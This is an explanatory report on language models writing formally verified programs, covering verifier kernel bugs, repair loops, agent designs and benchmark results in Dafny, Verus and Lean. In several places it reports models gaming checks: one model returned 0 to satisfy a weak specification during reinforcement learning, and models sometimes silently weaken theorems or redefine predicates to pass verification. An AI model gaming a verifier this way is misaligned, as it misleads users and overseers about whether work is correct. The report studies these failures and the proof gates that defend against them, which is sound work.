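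Paulson's point about kernel size fits the Collatz bug well, but his doubts about second checkers look too strong. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson also objects that storing complete proofs takes a lot of memory. But storing the proof lets the gate check it in a separate process that the author's code never enters, which matters much more when the author is an untrusted model.

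The developers added tests for the exploit, tightened the kernel's treatment of nested types and made nanoda a default part of their public comparator service. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of consistency, which Claude wrote under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a contradiction. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so the additional check takes little time.

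Con-leche is a Lean program, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make it give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages, so a proof that passes both versions is well protected against such bugs. But the official kernel checked con-leche's own consistency proof, so trust in that proof still depends on the official kernel having checked it correctly.

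In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to recheck the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But De Moura says that exporting and rechecking everything from scratch does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

### Solvers and compilers

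A Dafny gate has no small kernel to check its proofs, so it depends on the Z3 solver and on the translation of programs into formulas, which goes through an intermediate language called Boogie. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) notes that researchers have found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. Zhao and colleagues cite Z3's history of bugs as a reason not to rely on SMT-based tools alone.

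Other solvers have similar problems. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, which engineers use to verify zero-knowledge programs (cryptographic programs that prove a fact without revealing the data behind it). TBTL found and fixed the error while testing its own verifier. Running two solvers on the same formulas would help catch a bug in one of them, but not a mistake in the translation that produced the formulas.

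Nezamabadi and colleagues have shown how to remove much of this from the trusted base. In HOL4, a proof assistant with a small kernel, they defined the meaning of a subset of Dafny that includes loops, arrays and recursive methods. They then proved two tools correct against that definition. One generates proof obligations, which a user can prove in HOL4 without an SMT solver. The other compiles the program to CakeML, a language whose compiler to machine code has already been proved correct. They compiled and ran 18 example programs. The subset does not yet include objects, and the process still starts with Dafny's ordinary front end.

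Standard Dafny relies on two compilers in a row, as *Baking for Dafny* (2025) explains. Dafny translates the program into a language such as C# or Rust, and that language's tools build the executable. An error in either step can produce an executable that behaves differently from the program the verifier checked.

Lean's small kernel does not help here because it checks a program's logical definition, not the compiled version. Claude ran more than 105 million automated tests on the verified compression program that kirancodes.me describes. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. A miscalculated size there could make a buffer far too small. Replaying the proof in other kernels would not have revealed this error.

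A gate should therefore compile the program itself, with its own compiler and from the source it checked, instead of accepting an executable from the untrusted model. It can also require a proof about the compiled machine code, so that users don't have to trust the compiler. Even then, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that users still have to trust the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of how the operating system runs a program.

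## How language models write programs together with proofs

A model that writes verified code usually starts from a file containing the specification, the program's name and types, and any definitions that the specification uses. The model returns the missing program body and proof. As in a proof gate, a script inserts them into a fresh copy of the original file, rejects known ways of skipping the proof, and runs the verifier. Developers have to choose how many attempts the model gets, what it sees after a failure, and whether it can look things up.

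### One attempt or many

A single attempt uses the least compute, but it fails if even one invariant is missing. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 one attempt at each of 250 competition problems in Dafny, and fewer than one in eight of its programs passed.

In parallel sampling, the model answers the same question many times independently, and the script keeps the first answer that the verifier accepts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

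1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 5%, twenty independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. If p is almost zero, no practical number of attempts helps, because each one starts from nothing and repeats the same mistakes. Goedel-Prover, a system for mathematical proofs, made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems, according to Max Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

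### The verify-and-repair loop

In a repair loop, the verifier's error messages go back to the model, which submits a corrected version. This continues until the verifier accepts the program or the budget runs out. The method below adds the numbers from 1 to n and is a variation on an example from Breen and colleagues. Suppose this is a model's first attempt:

```dafny
method Total(n: nat) returns (t: int)
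  ensures t == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  t := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant t == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    t := t + i;
  }
}
```

The program is correct, but Dafny rejects it. The loop could then go like this:

| Round | Invariants | Dafny's message, in short | The model's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `t == i * (i + 1) / 2` | Could not prove the postcondition at the end of the method | Adds `i < n` |
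| 2 | The same, and `i < n` | Could not prove `i < n` on entry, or that the loop maintains it | Replaces `i < n` with `i <= n` |
| 3 | `t == i * (i + 1) / 2` and `i <= n` | No errors | None |

In round 1, the loop stops when i < n is false, so i is at least n. No invariant rules out a larger i, so it does not follow that t is the sum up to n. The model then adds the loop condition, i < n, as an invariant, which is too strong. It is false before the loop starts if n is 0, and otherwise becomes false when the last pass makes i equal to n. The postcondition error disappears only because i < n contradicts the loop's exit condition, and anything follows from a contradiction. The weaker invariant i ≤ n holds throughout, and together with the exit condition it gives i = n.

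The executable code stayed the same in all three rounds. If the code had been wrong, the messages might have looked the same, and the model would have had to work out whether to change the code or the invariant. Dafny can sometimes help by giving a counterexample, which in round 2 could be n = 0.

AxDafny adds several checks to this loop. One model writes a complete file. A script confirms that every `requires` and `ensures` clause of the original is still there and searches for constructs that skip a proof. Dafny then verifies the file, and a second model looks for subtler cheating, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true. The script allows extra clauses because helper methods need their own contracts, so it would miss an added precondition that made the main method's task trivial. The second model would have to catch that.

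Whatever fails goes back to the proposer, along with the previous attempt and a notebook of lessons from all earlier rounds. A model rewrites the notebook after each round. Other systems keep less of this history; in Tan's training set-up, for example, the model receives only the original problem, its latest attempt and the latest errors.

Breen and colleagues plotted AxDafny's success over 15 rounds. On tasks where the program already exists and only the invariants and assertions are missing, the share of verified programs rose by 25 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of that gain came in the first five rounds. When AxDafny also had to write the program, success rose more steadily. With up to 20 attempts per problem, it verified 56.4% of the competition problems. Some of the improvement over GPT-5.5's single attempts would have come from extra attempts alone, so the comparison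 does not show how much is due to the error messages.

### Repair against parallel sampling

Zhao and colleagues compared independent attempts with fewer, longer chains of repair for one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the total number of generations fixed. For example, 150 generations could be 150 separate attempts or ten chains of 15 rounds. In Dafny, Verus and Lean, repair did not clearly beat independent attempts, and long chains often did worse. The model's success rate stopped rising after about three or four rounds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model uses the error message as extra context for a new guess instead of correcting the old one.

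Gemini-3 Flash, by contrast, nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds and kept improving in Verus. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger models can make real use of feedback. That is plausible, but they ran the equal-compute comparison only on GPT-OSS-120B, so Gemini might have gained as much from independent attempts.

Repair rarely succeeded while Tan was training a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen to use Dafny's feedback, with up to four attempts per problem. Of 800 logged training runs, 242 succeeded at the first attempt and only 14 after a failure. In more than half of the runs where the first attempt failed, the model later submitted an empty or almost empty answer.

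In one such run, the model had to find the highest-ranking item in a list. Its first attempt contained a sensible loop with the invariant that the best item so far is among the first i items. Dafny could not prove that this held when the loop began. If the loop starts at i = 0, the first i items are an empty list, which can't contain the best item. Starting at i = 1, with the first item as the best so far, would solve the problem. The model instead submitted a pair of empty braces, and then nothing in its last two attempts.

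One of the rare successes was a program for finding a maximum. The first attempt included the invariant that the maximum so far equals the first element, which stops being true as soon as a larger element appears. The fourth attempt, which Dafny accepted, instead stated that the maximum is among the elements seen so far and that none of them exceeds it.

### Where models get stuck in each language

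Zhao and colleagues also sorted Gemini-3 Flash's errors by type over the 15 rounds. In Dafny, syntax and type errors mostly disappeared within the first few rounds. The remaining failures were unproved obligations, so the model could use the remaining rounds to work on the program's logic.

In Verus, many syntax and type errors remained until the end. Verus code sits inside Rust macros, so a model must follow both Rust's strict rules and Verus's own notation. It must also handle fixed-width integers and Rust's ownership rules, which control which part of a program may use a piece of memory. Dafny has unbounded integers and manages memory automatically. Zhao and colleagues add that models have seen little Verus code in training, but this cannot be the whole explanation because Dafny is rare too. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million Python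 files.

In Lean, the model often cited lemmas or tactics that do not exist, and it frequently failed to apply real lemmas correctly. A Lean proof often needs the exact name and form of a fact from a very large library. The model had only compiler feedback and could not search that library, which may explain part of its difficulty.

### Adding proofs to existing code

Hint generation is a narrower task, in which the program and its specification are fixed and the model supplies only invariants, assertions and lemmas. It suits code that people have already written and tested. The usual Dafny test, DafnyBench, consists of 782 verified programs with their invariants and assertions deleted. The model must add enough invariants and assertions for the proof to succeed, but they need not match the originals.

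*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a network of model-based agents designed around the particular features of Verus, a verifier for Rust. *PAgE 2026 Keynote* (2026), notes on a talk by Shan Lu, one of the system's developers, describes the agents' work in three phases. They first generate several candidate proofs, guided by a few worked examples. They then refine these candidates, and finally use Verus's error messages to debug what still fails.

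AutoVerus handles small algorithms. Its successor, VeruSAGE, targets large systems, where a proof may depend on definitions and lemmas from many files. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) collects 849 proof tasks from verified Rust projects, including operating-system kernels and storage systems. Each task is a separate file containing every definition the proof needs. The model therefore doesn't have to search for relevant code, and a failure means it could not write the proof.

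VeruSAGE's agents observe the state of the proof, reason about it and act. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026), which used the system in its own experiments, describes one version of the loop:

1. Verus checks the current code.
2. If the check fails, an error analyser reads the message.
3. A router chooses one of 35 repair actions, based on the type of error and the surrounding code.
4. One of 15 specialised sub-agents makes the change, for example by adding a lemma, switching on a particular proof mode or splitting a property into cases.
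5. The loop starts again, and it ends when the code verifies or after 20 attempts or 20 minutes.

This gives a model more guidance than a bare error message does. Some models need it more than others, and VeruSAGE uses different agent systems for o4-mini, GPT-5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet.

### Agents that search libraries

An agent can decide when to look up a lemma, inspect an unfinished proof or submit an answer. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), another MIT thesis, measured the effect of this freedom in Lean by comparing an agent with an older method. The older method gave a model five rounds of repair and started a new conversation for each. The agent kept one conversation throughout, could reason before each step, and could search Mathlib.

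GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of 423 tasks with the older method. With the new one, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty. It made about five searches per submission during the first ten calls. The hardest tasks involve arithmetic on very large numbers. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of these 62 tasks after twenty calls and 42 after thirty, so stopping at twenty would have made them look much harder than they were. Yao changed the conversation, the reasoning and the search tool together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

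Yao then tested whether a tree search would do better than one continuous agent. A parent agent sent out several sub-agents with different strategies and could build on any partial proof they returned. After fifty calls, this design had solved only 67.8% of the tasks. Each new sub-agent received the partial proof but not the searches behind it, so it spent most of its few turns looking up lemmas again. When new sub-agents inherited the full history of earlier ones, success rose to 88.2%. On the large-number tasks, this version led the single agent up to about 120,000 tokens per task, then fell behind. Yao argues that branching helps when the first strategy is wrong, but that interruptions hurt a long proof within one strategy.

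### Splitting a proof into lemmas

Tan built a Lean system that divides a difficult theorem into smaller ones. It first attempts a direct proof. If that fails, a model writes a sketch that states intermediate claims without proving them. The system treats each claim as a new theorem and may split it again. Once it has proved them all, it inserts the proofs into the sketch, and Lean checks the whole file, because proofs that pass separately may fail when combined.

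One task was to join two arrays and prove the result correct. Direct repair failed, but the system succeeded with three smaller claims:

- The length of the result is the sum of the two lengths.
- Every element of the first array keeps its position.
- Every element of the second array moves along by the length of the first.

On 26 tasks that a simpler prover had left unsolved, direct generation with up to five repairs solved 12, and the full system solved 18 at about seven times the cost. A basic version that split theorems but had no strong repair loop solved only 7, and adding repair doubled that to 14. On 30 harder tasks from a real cryptography library, the full system solved 2 and direct repair solved 3.

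Tan also found that giving the model search and inspection tools without further structure reduced the number of solved tasks from 12 to 6. This seems to contradict Yao's results. But Tan's run with tools made only about a third as many calls to the model as the run without them, which may partly explain the drop.

### General coding agents

Many of these specialised systems may be unnecessary for strong models. In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described using Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, to formalise a research paper in Lean. The agent ran the build, read the errors, edited the file and tried again. It often got stuck repeating similar fixes. The most damaging mistakes were misunderstandings that caused no build error, because the agent wrote them into its comments and later relied on those comments. The engineer thought the work had probably taken longer than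 it would have by hand.

Zoe Paraskevopoulou describes a much better experience from early 2026 in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). She works on CertiRocq, a compiler for functional programs with proofs in Rocq. She wanted to prove that one compiler pass, which rewrites programs into a simpler form called A-normal form, is correct. She had started this proof by hand some years earlier but put it aside because it was too complex and would have taken too long.

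She asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to study her existing proof for a related pass and use the same technique. The agent planned the proof, wrote a skeleton and helper lemmas, compiled them and worked through the errors, sometimes for many hours without supervision. After about four days it had completed a proof of roughly 7,800 lines. A comparable proof had taken her several months. She wrote no proof code herself, but she told the agent which obligation to prove next, and in the few places where it got stuck, she worked out the argument and explained it in ordinary language.

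The agent had an expert's proof to follow, so this is better evidence that models can adapt a known technique than that they can find a new one. Paraskevopoulou also warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. She could notice this because she knew the subject. A proof gate prevents such changes by comparing the theorem with its own fixed copy of the original.

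If a fixed specification is wrong, a repair loop will use up its whole budget trying to prove a false theorem. In the audit reported in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, agents could therefore stop and report that a task was impossible, giving an argument or counterexample. The benchmark's developers reviewed and accepted every fault the audit listed.

### Dafny as an intermediate language

Few organisations run Dafny programs directly, but a model can write and verify a program in Dafny and then compile it to Python, Rust or another common language. The user gets ordinary code without having to read the proof, but must also trust the compiler.

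Breen and colleagues compiled AxDafny's 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original competition tests on them. None gave a wrong answer, but only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. The specifications did not cover speed, so the model could choose slow algorithms that were easier to verify. Dafny's versions of sets and maps can also be slower than Python's native ones.

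The translation can also go the other way. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write Java, which it is much better at than Dafny, and use a tool to extract formal models from the Java. Dafny checks individual operations, while two other verifiers check properties such as freedom from deadlock. The system turns any failure into an instruction for the next version of the Java program. They tested this on three robot controllers of about 220 to 620 lines. All 15 runs with feedback ended in verified code, whereas none of 30 single attempts did. No run that received feedback only from the Java compiler produced verified code.

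The proofs in this approach are about the extracted models, so they apply to the Java program only if the extraction is faithful. Wei and colleagues limit the model to a subset of Java for this reason.

### Training on the verifier's verdict

A verifier can also improve the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. A verifier can supply the scores without human graders.

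In his first experiment, Tan had a small Qwen model write eight programs for each Dafny problem. A program earned 1 point if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise. Training then favoured the programs that scored above the average of their group of eight. If all eight receive the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. With a simple pass-or-fail score and a success probability of p, the chance of a mixed group of K programs is

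1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

For K = 8, this is over 99% when p is one half, but only about 8% when p is one in a hundred. Training therefore works best on problems the model already solves some of the time.

The average score on new problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 over a run that made about 200,000 calls to the verifier. But Tan found that the model had often exploited weak specifications. One required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. After he removed such problems, the average score peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097.

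The later experiment, which produced the repair logs, used a larger model and showed it Dafny's error messages. Success on the second attempt earned 0.75 points, and each further attempt reduced the reward by another quarter. The share of problems solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Nearly all successes came on the first attempt, so the model had mainly learned to write better Dafny rather than to repair its mistakes. Tan proposes training on pairs of failed and corrected proofs to teach repair directly.

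The verifier can also filter training data. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* describes a cycle in which a model generates Verus proofs, the verifier separates the correct ones from the incorrect, and the model trains on the results. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di, Chen and colleagues generate complete Rust programs with specifications and proofs. According to *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, they have produced about 6.9 million of these programs to give smaller, cheaper models an ability that had been largely confined to expensive ones.

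## How often models succeed on verification benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. For verified code, the score depends mainly on whether the verifier accepts the answer, with added checks that the model has not altered the specification or skipped the proof. Published success rates range from under 1% to 100%. They can differ widely even on the same problems, depending on what the model has to write, how many attempts it gets and how recent it is.

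### Four tasks

A verified program consists of a specification, code and a proof. *P³* (2026), a paper on planning code and proofs together, sorts benchmarks by which of these the model must write. Some require only the proof, some require code and proof, and some require all three. *P³* also counts hint completion, the task in DafnyBench, as a proof task, but it is usually easier than other proof tasks because any lemmas are already in the file.

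A full proof may also need new lemmas. According to *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, 361 of the 849 tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench come from two operating-system kernels and 118 from a key-value store (a simple kind of database). In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,006 problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each has a description, a specification, Rust code and a Verus proof, so researchers can test the parts separately or together. The median problem has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof, and the longest proof has 1,769 lines. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) later translated the problems into Lean. They work at Asymptotic, which makes the verifier.

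Some benchmarks give the model a specification and require it to write both the code and the proof, as a proof gate does. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest, with 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. ALGOVERI has 77 problems, all textbook algorithms with the same contract in all three languages. LCB-Pro-Dafny, on which Breen and colleagues tested AxDafny, consists of competition problems. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moves from single functions to 43 whole repositories in Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove.

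In end-to-end benchmarks, the model starts from ordinary language or code and also writes the specification. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 small Python exercises for Lean. *VERINA* has 189 Lean tasks and scores code, specifications and proofs separately. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) has 884 tasks in which the model writes Lean versions of existing Python programs, with theorems and proofs.

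### The best scores

The table gives the highest score by a single model or agent on each benchmark, under that benchmark's own scoring rule. It leaves out VeriBench, which does not report a success rate.

| Benchmark | Model writes | Language | Best score | Model and attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Hints | Dafny | 92.7% | Gemini-3.1-Pro, up to 20 | Breen and colleagues, 2026 |
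| VERINA | Proof | Lean | 4.9% | o3 | *VERINA*, 2026 |
| VeriContest | Proof | Verus | 13.8% | GPT-5.5, one | Xie and colleagues, 2026 |
| VeriContest, 50 longest proofs | Proof | Verus | 98% | Claude Opus 5.5, up to 10 | Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026 |
| VeriContest, translated | Proof | Lean | 100% | Claude Opus 5.5, up to 40 | Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Vericoding benchmark | Code and proof | Dafny | 67.5% | Claude Opus 4.1, five | Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 |
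| Vericoding benchmark | Code and proof | Verus | 30.9% | GPT-5, five | Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 |
| Vericoding benchmark | Code and proof | Lean | 17.9% | GPT-5, five | Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 |
| ALGOVERI | Code and proof | Dafny | 42.9% | GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
| ALGOVERI | Code and proof | Verus | 24.7% | Gemini-3 Flash, 15 rounds | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
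| ALGOVERI | Code and proof | Lean | 14.3% | GPT-OSS-120B, ten chains of 15 rounds | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | Code and proof | Dafny | 56.4% | AxDafny, up to 20 | Breen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Vero | Code and proof | Lean | 63% (27 of 43) | Best of four agent set-ups | Ye and colleagues, August 2026 |
| CLEVER | All three | Lean | 37% (59 of 161) | Claude Opus 4.6, three kinds of prompt | *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026 |
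| VeriContest | All three | Verus | 6.8% | GPT-5.5, one | Xie and colleagues, 2026 |

Rocq has fewer tests of this kind. Ye and colleagues list CoqStoq, a large collection of theorems from real Rocq repositories, but it tests only proofs.

### Attempts and newer models

In June 2024, the best score on DafnyBench was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. A year later, Bursuc and colleagues measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.1, and 96% of the programs were solved by at least one of the models they tried. Part of any such score comes from retries. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 92.7% in the table using Breen and colleagues' repair loop, but 68.5% with one attempt. That is almost the same as Claude 3 Opus's score two years earlier, but Claude 3 Opus could see Dafny's error messages and try again, so the similar scores don't mean that the two models are equally good.

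Success also depends on whether a model repairs its proofs or makes independent attempts. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal compute for only one model, but Xie and colleagues tested both on six models, including GPT-5.5, with 200 VeriContest proofs. GPT-5.5 completed 10.5% of the proofs with one attempt, 20.5% with ten independent attempts, and 48.5% after ten rounds of repair. GLM-4.7-Flash, a much weaker model, stayed at 2.5% with repair and reached 3.5% with independent attempts. This supports Zhao and colleagues' view that stronger models gain more from repair.

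The largest jump came from a newer model. The first version of VeriContest reported that GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, managed about one in seven proofs. By October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues had Lean proofs for every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems (some problems need more than one). An agent could submit up to 40 times per theorem, but 71% of the proofs passed on the first submission and none needed more than seven.

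Much of that could in principle be due to the Lean set-up, so Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original Verus task. They chose the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, which add at least 527 lines each. The model proved 18 of them on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Its first-attempt rate of 36% on these problems was more than twice GPT-5.5's rate on the whole benchmark.

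Smaller models have improved as well. Serbanuta and colleagues gave nine models the same ten Lean theorems at five levels of reasoning effort. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight of the ten theorems at the lowest level and all ten at all the others. The change from none to nearly all is too large to be chance, even in a sample of ten theorems. Published scores can therefore be out of date within months, and several in the table come from models their makers have since replaced.

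### The effect of the language

The vericoding benchmark's best-known results are 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These are the shares of problems that at least one of nine models solved. Each model had five attempts on most problems, so the nine models together had up to 45 attempts per problem. The best single models scored much lower, as the table shows.

Bursuc and colleagues did not use exactly the same problems in each language, but they translated most of the VERINA problems into Dafny and Verus, which allows a fairer comparison. At least one model solved 87% of that group in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean, a gap about as wide as on the whole benchmark.

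ALGOVERI gives a cleaner test because experts aligned its contracts by hand. Gemini-3 Flash scored 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in both Verus and Lean. GPT-OSS-120B, with ten chains of repair, did better in Lean than in Verus. Dafny was the easiest language for all three models, but the order of Verus and Lean depended on the model.

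Xie and colleagues also report that models writing Verus often copy the mathematical types `int` and `nat` from the specification into the executable code, where those types do not exist. The program then fails to compile even if the algorithm is right. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models have trained mostly on mathematics rather than on programs. All nine models together solved only 7.6% of a group of 603 Lean tasks that use a recent Lean feature for Hoare triples.

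These gaps may not last. Of the 50 long Verus problems that Serbanuta and colleagues tested, 47 also have Lean versions, which contain 65 theorems in total. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 65, 50 of them at the first submission. The agents had more help in Lean, so this doesn't show that Lean is easier. They had the English description and worked examples, could run Lean freely between submissions, and could consult other accepted proofs, whereas in Verus the model received only the specification, the code and the verifier's messages. Still, both results are close to the maximum, so for this kind of problem the choice of language no longer determines whether a strong model succeeds.

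### When the model also writes the specification

VeriContest shows the effect of the task most clearly, because the model and the problems stay the same. With one attempt at each part, GPT-5.5 scored:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Code from the description | 97.5% |
| Specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Proof from the specification and code | 13.8% |
| All three from the description | 6.8% |

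If success on each part were independent, the first three rates would multiply to 7.7%, close to the 6.8% that Xie and colleagues measured. The separate rates are therefore enough to explain the low end-to-end score. It is low mainly because few proofs succeed, and frequent errors in the specification roughly halve it. *VERINA* found the same order in Lean for the older model o3, which scored 72.6% on code, 52.3% on specifications and 4.9% on proofs.

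Models also interpret formal specifications less accurately than ordinary language. GPT-5.5's score on code fell from 97.5% to 77.4% when it received only the specification, and to 84.5% when it received both the specification and the description. Bursuc and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding a description made no significant difference. The models they tested also had to write a proof, so a small improvement in the code would barely change the success rate if most failures came from the proof.

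Scoring a specification is difficult, because two people can formalise the same sentence differently. CLEVER's solution is strict. The model does not see the official specification while it writes its own, and must then prove the two equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that it meets the official version. Thakur and colleagues wrote the official specifications in a form that does not give away the code. For the exercise "add x and y", for example, the specification requires that

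result − x − y = 0

That was the only one of the 161 problems that any system solved end to end in 2025, when systems had 600 seconds per problem. In 2026, the audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* ran three coding agents with more time and better tools. Under the same rule, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 55 problems, GPT-5.4 solved 56 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 solved 35. An extra round, in which Claude could propose several specifications for one description, raised its total to 59.

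Even 59 understates what the agents could do, because about half of the official specifications were wrong. A correct specification cannot be equivalent to a wrong one, so the agents failed those problems even though their specifications were correct. For another 13 problems, the description allowed more than one reasonable reading, and the agents never chose the official one. In one round, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 157 of the 161 problems, but could prove only 56 of them equivalent to the official version. When any acceptable reading counted, Claude succeeded end to end on 151 of the 157 solvable problems, or 96%, compared with 37% when only the official reading counted. The 96% figure is more generous because an agent judged whether each specification was acceptable, although the researchers inspected Claude's judgements.

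VeriBench gives the model only a Python program, so the model has to decide what is worth proving about it. Miranda and colleagues measure whether the Lean file compiles, whether its theorems have complete proofs, and how closely the theorems match those a person wrote for the same program. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three measures, so it is not a success rate, and a low result on any one of them lowers it. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.29, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22, and Leanstral v2 scored 0.10.

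All the files from Codex and Claude Code compiled, but their theorems scored at most 0.105 for agreement with the human-written ones. At 0.105, the overall score would be only 0.47 even if the other two parts were perfect. The exact figures are uncertain because another model judged the agreement, and a similar automatic judge matched human ratings only moderately well. A theorem that differs from the human-written one is also not necessarily bad. Still, the gap is large enough to support Miranda and colleagues' conclusion that choosing the right theorem is at least as hard for these agents as proving it.

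A high score is much easier to get when there is no official specification to compare with. Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, had open-weight models write complete Dafny programs from contest descriptions. Almost every attempt failed when the model had only the description. With the method's signature (its name, inputs and outputs) and the verifier's error messages, Gemma 4-31B reached a verification rate of 90.9% (10 of 11 problems). With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to nearly 100%. The models wrote their own contracts, and a trivial contract could pass Dafny, so Erfan and colleagues also ran the programs on public test cases.

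### Harder problems and larger programs

A benchmark's average score can combine very different success rates on easy and hard problems. On LCB-Pro-Dafny, AxDafny verified 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. On ALGOVERI, models did fairly well on sorting and basic data structures but struggled with graph algorithms and balanced trees. A model needs to consider only a few nodes to prove that a single rotation keeps a tree in order, but it has to reason about the whole tree to prove that insertion keeps it balanced.

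Zhao and colleagues argue that easy problems inflated scores on the vericoding benchmark. Most of the benchmark's tasks have solutions of under 100 lines, and success fell as solutions became longer. Bursuc and colleagues also found that specification length predicted success less well than solution length, since a short specification can require a long proof.

Repositories add another difficulty, because all the parts have to fit together. In Vero, an agent solves a repository only if it proves every one of its specifications, and there are about 63 per repository on average. Suppose an agent could prove each specification with probability 99%, independently of the others. It would then complete a repository of 63 with probability

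0.99⁶³ ≈ 53%

An agent can therefore be very good at individual proofs and still leave many repositories unfinished. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 repositories but proved nothing in the hardest ones. Every agent failed to complete ten of the repositories, even when Ye and colleagues supplied the code. The hard specifications described properties that several modules have to maintain together. Agents tended to try to prove these specifications one by one instead of first building a library of shared lemmas.

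Letting agents write the code helped on easier repositories, where they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. On harder repositories, changing the code often broke proofs elsewhere.

### Problems the model may have seen

Many benchmarks use public problems, and some have public answers. A model that has trained on the answers may reproduce them instead of working out a proof. DafnyBench carries this risk because many of its programs come from GitHub. VeriContest's Verus proofs have been on GitHub since May 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore cannot rule out that the model had trained on some of the 49 proofs it produced in Verus.

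Serbanuta and colleagues' Lean result is stronger evidence of ability, because nobody had written Lean proofs of those theorems before. But the main idea of a proof could still have come from the model's training data. For a program that reverses the digits of an integer, the agent used essentially the same loop invariant as the public Verus proof. They say that the agent found it independently, but they can show only that it did not have access to the Verus proof while it worked. Even if the invariant came from training data, the agent still had to write about 150 lines of Lean around it.

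Ye and colleagues used the same approach for Vero, translating repositories from Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq into Lean so that no published Lean proof existed. However, a lack of training data cannot explain all the low scores. CLEVER is built from some of the best-known exercises in the field, and in 2025 models still failed all but one.

A remembered proof is as valid as a new one, so a proof gate can safely accept it. But a benchmark full of familiar exercises may overstate how well a model will do on a company's own code. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how far their results carry over to customers' programs, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

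### What a score means for a proof gate

If a model succeeds on 60 out of 100 tasks, a proof gate releases a program for those 60 and nothing for the other 40. As long as the checker is sound, no released program violates its specification, whether the model succeeds on 90% of tasks or on 5%.

Ordinary coding scores work differently. GPT-5.5's 97.5% on VeriContest's code task means that about 25 of its 1,006 programs failed the tests. Someone who used all 1,006 without tests would have about 25 faulty programs and would not know which ones.

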